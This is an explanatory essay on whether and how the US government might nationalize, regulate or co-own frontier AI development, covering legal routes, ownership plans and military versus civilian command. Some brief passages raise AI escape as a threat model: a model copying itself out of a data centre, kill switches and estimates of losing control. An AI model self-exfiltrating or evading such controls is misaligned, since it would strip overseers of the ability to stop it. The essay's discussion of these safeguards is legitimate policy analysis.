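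A government has defences that a company lacks. Its intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work, and it can guard a site with armed force. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could protect its weights if China made stealing them a top priority.

This evidence supports state protection more than state management. Harris and Harris write that fixing the weakness the operators found would cost the data centre a few hundred thousand dollars, and a law or contract could require companies to do so. Replacing Chinese components would take years whether the government or a company employed the researchers. Harris and Harris also recommend securing the existing companies even if no national project follows.

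*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that the government is only a customer for steel, explosives, computing and electricity, even though its armed forces need them all. Electricity is a poor comparison for AI because a thief can copy a model and the copy will work as well as the original, while nobody can steal a power station that way.

A single project could also apply one safety threshold. A company that pauses to test a model may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Aschenbrenner imagines officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous. In a merged project, no domestic rival could overtake them during the delay. Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt development if there were a serious security breach, if a system looked too hard to control, or if oversight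 seemed likely to fail. Congress could create a safety board by statute and give it this power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) identifies seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

Merging the companies would not end the race between countries. In Aschenbrenner's example, the officials are still considering the delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The commission's programme would officially exist to race, so its managers would have to justify every pause to a Congress that had funded it to move fast. A mistake in setting a single threshold would also affect all the most advanced work in the country. When there are several companies, a cautious one can at least show that a competitor's tests are too weak.

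Supporters also argue that only a government has the right to make these decisions. Democracies put their armed forces under elected leaders, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to be the most powerful weapon. He does not want a chief executive or a non-profit board to command it. Schneier and Sanders hope public ownership would make models more open, free them from advertising and limit their training to properly licensed data.

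Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism reported that he told the same audience nationalization did not seem very likely.

Public ownership does not guarantee public consent. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Voters would have little say over an agency whose work was secret and whose director answered only to the president.

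### When a contract cannot specify quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a more general model of when governments should hire contractors and applies it to private prisons. In the model, the choice depends on what a contract leaves out. A prison contract can specify the number of beds but cannot fully describe how guards should treat prisoners. Similarly, an AI contract can require a safety test but cannot specify how hard the testers should look for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

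In the model, the person running the service can make two kinds of effort, both measured in money:

- Effort *e* finds ways to cut costs. It saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by an amount worth *b(e)* to the public.
- Effort *i* finds ways to improve quality. The improvement is worth *β(i)*.

Society does best when the manager chooses *e* and *i* to maximise *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

A private contractor owns the facility, so it can cut costs without permission and keep the savings. To profit from a quality improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price, and by assumption it gets half the gain. It therefore maximises *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*. It ignores the damage *b(e)*, so it cuts costs too far.

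A government manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The government can also use part of any new idea without the manager's help, so the manager can bargain over only a fraction of the gain, *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1. The manager maximises *½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*. The manager therefore takes the damage to quality, *b(e)*, into account, but receives so little of any gain that both kinds of effort are too low. The contractor also innovates less than society would like, though more than the government manager does unless *λ* is 1.

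An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects can conflict. Suppose a thorough safety test costs $40 million, and skipping it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The added expected harm is $100 million. The contract requires a test but cannot define a thorough one, so the company can run a token test that costs almost nothing. If it would pay only 5% of the damage, it saves $40 million and expects to lose $5 million, for a gain of $35 million, while society as a whole loses $60 million. A government manager could not keep the $40 million, and so would run the full test.

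Suppose also that whoever runs the project could invent a better way to detect dangerous behaviour. Inventing it would cost $20 million, and the method would be worth $100 million. The company could bargain for half the value, or $50 million, so it would do the work. If *λ* is 0.2, the government manager would get only $10 million and would not do it. The table compares each operator with a project that runs the full test but does not invent the new method.

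| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Private operator | Government operator |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of its choice about the test | −60 | 0 |
| Effect of its choice about the new method | +80 | 0 |
| **Total if an accident costs $5 billion** | **+20** | **0** |
| **Total if an accident costs $10 billion** | **−80** | **0** |

In this example, government operation is better if an accident would cost more than $6 billion. Nobody can estimate the damage from a frontier AI accident that precisely, so the calculation cannot establish whether government operation is better for a real project.

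Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for public operation is stronger when cost cuts do serious damage that a contract cannot prevent, when innovation in quality matters little, and when contracts are awarded corruptly. The case for private operation is stronger when contracts or competition can protect quality, when innovation matters a great deal, or when patronage and powerful unions are a serious problem in government. They thought governments should run their own armed forces, police and foreign policy, but contractors were well suited to collecting rubbish and making weapons.

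Like the armed forces, frontier AI could do enormous hidden damage, but it also depends on constant innovation, as weapons production does. This suggests having a contractor do the research while government staff test the models, guard the weights and approve training runs, the tasks where a hidden shortcut would be most dangerous. Harris and Harris propose a similar division.

The model assumes that the contractor keeps what it saves, so it fits a GOCO laboratory, whose costs the government reimburses, less well. In *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, Dalen and Moen extended the model to contracts in which the government shares the costs and private managers can run up extra costs for their own benefit or to subsidise other business. An AI company with such a contract might have little reason to skip a test to save money, but it could charge the government for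 research that improved its own products.

The model also assumes that the main temptation is to save money. In an AI race, the main temptation might be to save time, and public employees could feel it as strongly as anyone. For example, an official who skipped a test to beat China might be promoted for it, even without keeping any of the money saved.

### How the government could take control

The safest legal route would be for Congress to pass a law creating the project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent, because it made the government the sole owner of fissile material and of the plants that produced it in quantity. But most of that property was already public, while today's frontier models belong to companies, so Congress would probably have to compensate them under a similar law.

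The government could also buy the companies with money from Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would likely be worth more than $1 trillion each when they went public. Buying both at that price would cost more than the government's annual discretionary spending. Smaller stakes cost less, and the government has acquired them in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026). But a minority shareholder cannot normally order a company to stop a training run.

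The companies would be cheaper to buy if investors lost confidence. Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in at that point, and Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout should mean nationalization. Waiting for a crash might save a great deal of money, but the models could become dangerous while the companies were still thriving and expensive to buy.

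If the owners refused to sell, the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts usually set at fair market value, so a forced sale would not be much cheaper than a voluntary one. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, and model weights would probably qualify. Officials need authority from Congress to take property, however, and the general federal law covers only real estate, so it might let them take a data centre but not the model inside it.

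Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would face an immediate challenge under the Fifth Amendment. France paid large sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s, but Ackerman rejects that approach for AI.

He would instead rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence and make companies put government orders first. An administration might use the Act to demand computing time or priority access to a model. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using it to set up a public cloud-computing service. An administration can also threaten to use the Act. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive that the Pentagon would do so if the company rejected his terms. Two Democratic senators called this extortion in a statement published by the Senate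 Banking Committee.

Ordering a company to serve the government first does not transfer its ownership. The Act once allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Ackerman concedes that outright nationalization may be impossible under what remains of the Act. He suggests Congress could restore the power when it renews the Act. Otherwise, officials could set contract prices just above the level that would count as confiscation, or put failing companies into receivership. A Republican bill to renew the Act would codify the government's practice of taking equity stakes in companies, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026).

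A president in a hurry might try to seize a company without a new law. President Truman did this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers gave notice of a national strike. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer then told the presidents of the steel companies to keep running the mills for the United States, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

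Less than two months later, the court ruled six to three that the seizure was unconstitutional, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power. Some laws at the time did allow the government to take property, including the part of the Defense Production Act that has since lapsed, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about how far this limit went. Louis Fisher notes in an encyclopedia entry on the case that only two of them insisted that a president must always have specific authority from the Constitution or a statute. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion, which the National Constitution Center calls influential, argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress.

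A president who seized an AI company could argue that Congress had been silent about AI. The company could reply that Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act many times without restoring the power to requisition property, which looks more like a refusal. Ackerman hopes judges would defer to the president on national security, and is willing to add justices to the Supreme Court if they do not. Justice Harold Burton, who also voted against Truman, pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to authorise action in such an emergency, so the simpler solution is for a president who wants to take over an AI company to ask Congress first.

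### Whether the staff would stay

None of these routes would transfer the researchers. Taking a data centre would not let the government force the people who worked there to build the next model. Schneier and Sanders note that frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear. If the staff left, the government might pay hundreds of billions of dollars for weights that would soon be out of date.

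Compensation could make the problem worse. Many researchers own shares in their companies, so paying shareholders a fair price would make it easier for those researchers to retire. Paying nothing would wipe out much of their savings and give them a reason to refuse to cooperate. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave over civil-service pay, and write that they "can go elsewhere" if other companies can still afford them.

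Security rules would remove more people. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and a secret government project would probably exclude many of them. Aschenbrenner expects the rest to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The security measures that were the government's main reason for taking over would therefore also deprive it of some of the staff it needed.

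Supporters have some good replies. If the government took over every leading lab, researchers would have fewer well-paid options in the United States, although they could still move abroad or start companies in other fields. Congress could exempt the project from normal pay limits. Some researchers might welcome the change. When Jeremie Harris visited one lab, a researcher took him aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI research, and others made the same request. Britain brought its nuclear weapons establishment back under state control in 2021 without having to recruit a new workforce, though its specialists had fewer other employers to choose from than AI researchers do.

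The project might also need fewer people as AI automates more of the research. Aschenbrenner expects a core team of only a few hundred. By February 2025, insiders had told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. The government could afford to pay a small team very well, but losing even a few members could set the project back badly.

The simplest way to keep the staff is to leave them with their current employers, as Sawyer did at the steel mills and as Aschenbrenner's joint venture probably would. But company managers would still decide who worked on safety, what they earned and whether to promote them, so the government would not control much of the daily work even though it was in command of the project.

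## The case for leaving ownership with companies

A government can leave the researchers, computers and model weights with the companies and take only the powers it needs. For example, it could require a permit for large training runs without buying shares or hiring engineers. This would cost taxpayers much less than buying the companies. It would also keep some power outside the government, with people who could refuse an order. Supporters have proposed several versions, which differ mainly in what the government could stop and what it would promise not to take.

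### Adding controls one at a time

Soft nationalization can range from requesting information to having officials help run the company. The government might also set security standards, vet staff, restrict who can buy a model or limit how the company uses its computers. Most of these controls address a specific national security concern, and none transfers ownership. A government could gain much of an owner's power this way without announcing a takeover.

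Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how four modest duties could grow into strong controls:

| What a company does at first | What the government could require later |
|---|---|
| Tells the government about a large training run | A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough) and official approval before the run starts |
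| Describes its security | Fixed standards, which it might need help from intelligence agencies to meet |
| Reports its large data centres | Records of how it uses its chips, and access for inspectors |
| Shares the results of its own safety tests | Tests by outsiders, and official permission to release the model |

The government could enforce these rules by stopping companies that break them from acquiring the huge numbers of advanced chips that frontier training needs. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if developers learned to train leading models with far less computing power or on chips spread across many sites. In December 2026, federal policy still relied on voluntary versions of the duties in the left-hand column.

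The defence industry is the usual precedent for control without ownership. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the US government typically owns no shares in Lockheed Martin or Boeing but has a great deal of control over them. It is the main buyer of their weapons, decides who gets a security clearance, limits foreign investment and stations its own staff at their plants. AI companies would be harder to control through purchasing. They can sell to businesses and consumers worldwide, so a cancelled Pentagon order that could ruin a maker of fighter jets might do them little harm.

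The gradual approach lets officials match controls to the danger and drop any that do not work. Its weakness is that nobody has to design the whole system. One agency might control a company's chips, another its contracts and a third its security clearances, while none has the authority to stop a training run.

### Open global investment

Bostrom wants limits on the government as well as on companies. In his open global investment model, one or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world. The government of the country where a company was based would regulate it, and could block dangerous products, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In return, that government could promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

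Bostrom's example has three classes of share, all entitling their owners to profits. A Class A share would have 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. The other classes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and the company's founders might get Class C. If 1 share in 100 were Class C and the rest were Class A, the Class C owners would have 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration, and would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely. But a company could easily use such classes to spread profits widely while leaving most of the votes with a few owners.

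Investors would have to believe the government's promises. Bostrom suggests writing those promises into laws and treaties, and keeping some data centres and model weights abroad so that no government could seize everything. Several foreign governments could also hold digital keys to the American data centres, which would stop working unless enough of those governments kept sending a signal.

These protections would also make it harder to stop dangerous work. A court in California could not easily enforce an order against a data centre in another country, and a copy of the weights held there could keep running after an American shutdown. This ownership model needs a host country that can halt the company without being able to seize it, but many of the same powers are useful for both.

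Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people shared a project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

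This comparison is better evidence about money than about power. It assumes that ownership of the AI company would be distributed like share ownership in general. With three classes of share, votes could be far more concentrated than profits. Bostrom's assumption that every American would have equal influence over the state project is generous to that project.

Foreign investors might also have less reason to race. A Chinese fund with a large stake in an American company would profit from its success and might have some say in what it built. Bostrom does not expect China to give up its own projects as a result, but he thinks this might reduce their urgency or scale. An American government worried about Chinese spies might refuse to let the fund invest.

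### A purchasing programme

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is a simpler model. The government paid for some of the research and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Under Pfizer's first contract, the government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. The government got vaccines within a year without taking over the companies.

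Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposes a similar programme in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The government would define success and write the tests for it. It would also pay for a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, protect the work from foreign spies and form partnerships with allies. Laye is certain that this would produce AIR-10, the system that speeds up AI research tenfold, within a year.

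Leading AI companies need this kind of help less than vaccine makers did. Companies hesitate to build a factory for a vaccine that may fail, so a guaranteed order can change their plans. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection of close to $600 billion in AI investment in the United States in 2026. Another large order might speed up the work a little, but it would not give the government a way to slow it down. Warp Speed left safety decisions to an existing drug regulator, and no federal agency has the same power over AI models.

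A purchasing programme would be more useful for things the market undersupplies. The government could commission data centres secure enough to resist foreign intelligence agencies, or better ways to detect dangerous behaviour, and pay only if they worked. It could also make safety a condition of its contracts, but a company that disliked the condition could turn down the contract and sell its model to someone else.

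### A company owned by several governments

Intelsat was an organisation through which governments jointly built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Member countries put in money, received a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated it at first, and other countries gained influence later.

The philosopher Will MacAskill adapts this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. It would own the resulting models, so the companies would keep their researchers but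 lose the most valuable asset. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without its approval.

The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so four of the nine founders could block them.

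The requirement for two-thirds of the votes may be weaker than it looks. If companies bought all 23% and their shares did not count in the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The other founders would then have to rely on the rule that counts countries. MacAskill's list of major decisions also leaves out the start of a training run, though a general policy on how to scale up safely would need two-thirds of the votes.

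He adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the computing power would be outside the country, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. If a single country could use the kill switches alone, New Zealand could halt the project. That would be a strong check, but the United States might not sign a treaty that included it.

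Belfield's proposal for an allied public-private partnership would require less from the United States. It is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin was the main contractor and allied countries contributed money in return for work and early access to the aircraft. For AI, the allies and companies would first agree on a pilot project and order next-generation chips. They would then build a data centre, train one frontier model and expand if that went well. Later they could absorb rival projects and use the partnership to negotiate with adversaries.

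Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies. The allies' main protection would be the threat to leave the project. Dutch and Taiwanese companies are essential to the supply of advanced chips, so their governments could seriously damage the project by leaving while it was still expanding. Once the United States had a finished model on its own soil, it would need them less.

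One researcher ranks a private project, a national project and an allied one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. The F-35 is also a discouraging precedent on cost, since the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

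### Shares without control

Several American politicians want the public to own part of AI companies. Owning shares may bring in money without giving the government any power over the companies' work, so the terms of ownership matter more than the percentage owned.

The boldest plan is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund that held the shares would be worth about $7 trillion. It would distribute 5% of its value each year, enough at first to pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI work within 90 days. Half of any new shares a company later issued, even to pay its staff, would also go to the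 fund (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026).

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and one would have to be an expert in AI safety. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's solvency.

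The commissioners would have real power, because Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wants the government to have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Half the votes would usually be enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. The annual payments could erode this power. Many AI companies pay no dividends, so the commissioners might have to sell shares to fund the payments, and each sale would reduce their votes.

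The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, but it does not predict who would win. The owners would probably argue that the government was taking their property without just compensation. They might also argue that the measure was a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill calls the measure an excise tax, and supporters could answer that Congress has broad power to impose such taxes. The courts may never have to decide, because the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

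President Trump likes the idea of public shares but has been vague about the details. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public a partner in the AI revolution, saying, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In an interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company.

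OpenAI has been more willing to share ownership. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Two existing federal deals show how much the terms can vary. The government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel, and it holds a "golden share" in US Steel that gives it special powers (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026).

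| Plan or precedent | Public stake | Votes and board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | Full votes and equal representation on the board |
| Altman's reported idea | 5% | None announced |
| Trump's idea | Not specified | None announced |
| Intel | About 10% | No board seat; the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters |
| US Steel | No share of profits | A veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters |

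A golden share would be more useful for safety than a small ordinary stake. It could give the government a veto over a large training run or the transfer of weights abroad, and taxpayers would not have to buy 5% or 50% of the company. But it would not pay the dividend that Trump and Sanders both want to offer voters.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the important question is whether the public gets a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They note that Trump's officials demanded a government stake in Intel with little or no public discussion. The stake has made a large profit on paper but has given voters no more say over Intel.

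Owning shares gives investors especially little control at Anthropic, which filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the company has five classes of common stock, only one of which investors can buy. Founder LLC, whose seven members include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the US government bought a tenth of all the other shares, it would have about 5% of the votes on those matters.

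A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic designed the trust to have five members with no financial interest in the company (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees support them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough of the founders have left.

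This structure could make it easier to pause for safety, because impatient shareholders could not vote the managers out. But it leaves the company's decisions to a few people whom neither voters nor ordinary shareholders can remove, which is far from the widely shared control Bostrom hopes for. Even the Sanders bill might not completely change this, because half of all ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the general votes. Lawyers would also have to work out how to hand over half of a single Class F share.

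### Whether one project would be safer

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar conclude that merging the leading companies would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. They question the assumption, made in many proposals for a state project, that a merger would be safer than letting the companies compete.

Supporters of company ownership agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but they doubt the effect would be large, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when companies try to look more responsible than their rivals.

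The effect of merging projects on a race with China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's chips could give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response. A large American project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and a promise to beat China could make pausing harder.

A merged project could be more secure than separate companies, since it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it harder and earlier. If the project were much larger than the companies it replaced, it could have more people and buildings to protect than all of them combined. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to help more against less capable thieves of model weights than against China.

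Their main worry is concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with the skill to expose its misconduct, and no competitor to push it to sell its best models widely. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because, they note, there is only one president. This would make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. Congress could require a central project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could cancel that requirement more easily than it could abolish competing companies.

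Davidson and Hadshar list several ways they could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure several companies at once, or regulation might fail to slow them down. China might have too few chips to respond. Someone might design a central project with effective checks. Their conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they put below 10%. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for a better chance to pause.

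Events since 2024 have weakened one part of the argument against a merger. The argument compared a merger with well-regulated competition, on the assumption that the US government would be able and willing to require strong security at several companies. Two years later, the government relies on voluntary promises. A merger may still be worse, but competition between the companies is less regulated than the argument assumed.

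They also reject the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. Antitrust law would also make a monopoly harder to create. They think doing either arrangement well rather than badly matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies. Or separate companies could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

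Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts public shareholdings and profit-sharing deals as "soft nationalization" and opposes them too. He argues that people find out which ideas work when many firms try different things in a market. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech. Instead of public ownership, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

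The case for company ownership is strongest against plans that favour a single company. One version of Bostrom's model would let the government subsidise its chosen company, hold back competitors and waive antitrust rules, and officials could easily choose the wrong company. A fund that owned half of every AI company might also prefer that they did not compete. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives at consumers' expense. But such a fund could also ask every company to pause at once, which no single competitor can do.

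Thierer's argument is weaker on safety. Competition can reveal which chatbots people like because customers notice bad ones and leave. But customers cannot see whether a company properly tested its newest model before using it internally, and the victims of an accident may never have been customers. Rules for all companies could address this, but they would have to include some power to stop a company.

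### When two vetoes are better than one

The main objection to leaving ownership with companies is that they would keep their commercial incentives and political influence. Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic filing supports the concern about incentives. The company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The founders' control may protect Anthropic from its shareholders, but it does not protect the company from competition. Anthropic supports slowing frontier development only if the whole industry slows down.

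Bostrom replies that the company and the government would check each other, an arrangement he calls a "dual veto". The government could stop a company from building something dangerous for profit. The company could refuse to build something that officials wanted to misuse, and its staff could resign or alert the public. There is good reason to keep some power outside the government, because in a state project the same officials would both give the order and decide whether it was safe.

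A second veto helps most when its holder judges independently of the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company and a regulator would each stop 60% of dangerous training runs. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so together they would stop 84%. If the regulator relied on the company's tests, it would repeat the company's mistakes, and together they would still stop only 60%. If fear of China made each willing to stop only 10%, two independent vetoes would stop 19%.

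The most serious failure is therefore that the government and the company both want speed, and this is realistic. Trump opposes AI regulation because he thinks it could put companies out of business. A public stake in those companies could strengthen his opposition. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help it grow. An official who halted a training run might then be blamed for losing public money as well as for helping China.

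Political influence can weaken the government's veto too. Bostrom sees an advantage in powerful people owning shares, because they would resist an unfair seizure of the company, but they would have the same reason to resist a justified shutdown. Officials can also weaken the company's veto by threatening its contracts or invoking the Defense Production Act. If the two sides depend on each other's goodwill, they may avoid using their vetoes at all.

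Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI improved very quickly. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or a board that watches it continuously. These would give the government better information, but officials who worked beside the company's managers every day might start to think like them.

The United States does not yet have two vetoes, because the government has no general power to stop a training run. Congress could create that power without the government buying any shares. In case the company and the administration both want to move fast, Congress could also give a veto to someone outside both. In MacAskill's plan, US allies would hold that veto. They would have less to gain from an American lead, though they would also receive a share of the profits.

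## Military or civilian control, and who answers to the public

A government that takes charge of a frontier AI project has to choose an agency to run it. In the United States, that could be the Defense Department, an intelligence agency, or a civilian body such as the Energy Department or a new commission. The word "civilian" can mislead, because the president and the defence secretary are civilians and already command the armed forces. People who want civilian control of AI mean that the organisation building the most capable models should not also fight wars or spy.

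### The case for each

Supporters of military command expect foreign intelligence services to attack the project from its first day, so they want it run by people who already operate classified networks, guard bases with armed troops and look for spies among their own staff. A civilian agency can borrow guards, but it may ignore their advice when security slows its researchers. The armed forces are also used to building large sites quickly, and the Pentagon has long experience getting its orders filled before commercial ones.

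A clear chain of command would help most in an emergency. If a model started copying itself out of a data centre at three in the morning, an officer with standing orders could cut the power, and investigators could later find out who ordered what. Five commissioners would first have to convene and vote. They could avoid that delay by appointing a duty officer, but that would recreate part of the chain of command.

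The case for civilian control is stronger on the question of the project's purpose. A frontier model can plan cyberattacks, look for new drugs or check tax returns, and a department that Congress judges on winning wars will probably give most of its computing power to military tasks. Civilian scientists can publish more, which lets outsiders find their mistakes. Allies and foreign researchers may also be more willing to work with a civilian agency.

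Civilian command also puts a barrier between building a weapon and deciding to use it. If the builder commands no troops, the armed forces have to ask for the weapon, and someone outside their chain of command has a chance to object. This barrier would be weaker for AI than for bombs, because handing over a model can mean copying a file or opening an account, and the builder will already be using it for its own research.

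Participants in the forecasting workshop thought the military or the intelligence agencies were almost as likely as not to control a government-led project.

### How the Army ran the bomb project

The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District in August 1942 to build the atomic bomb, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge the next month. Groves answered to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. The Military Policy Committee supervised him. Its chairman, Vannevar Bush, was a civilian engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, and the other members were a general and an admiral.

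Within days of his appointment, Groves had authority to claim the highest priority for scarce materials. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after his appointment. He divided the work into compartments, so people learned only what they needed for their own jobs.

However, the Army never fully commanded the scientists. Groves planned to make the researchers at Los Alamos Army officers. Robert Oppenheimer was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military rank would damage the science, and Groves gave way. Bacher agreed to come only on the condition that he would resign the day the laboratory became military. Oppenheimer also held a weekly meeting where scientists discussed problems across compartments, although Groves disliked it. The best-known example of military command therefore depended on exempting the people whose knowledge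 mattered most, who worked for the university that held the operating contract.

Military command also failed to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Dividing the work into compartments would have limited what he could steal, but people in his part of the laboratory needed to see the whole design. Researchers who train a frontier model may need similarly broad access.

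The project was much better at keeping the secret from Congress. For its first years it drew its money from general Army budget headings that did not mention a bomb. In June 1943 a Senate committee on war spending, led by Harry Truman, began asking about the large plant at Hanford. Truman stopped after Stimson telephoned and asked him to. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

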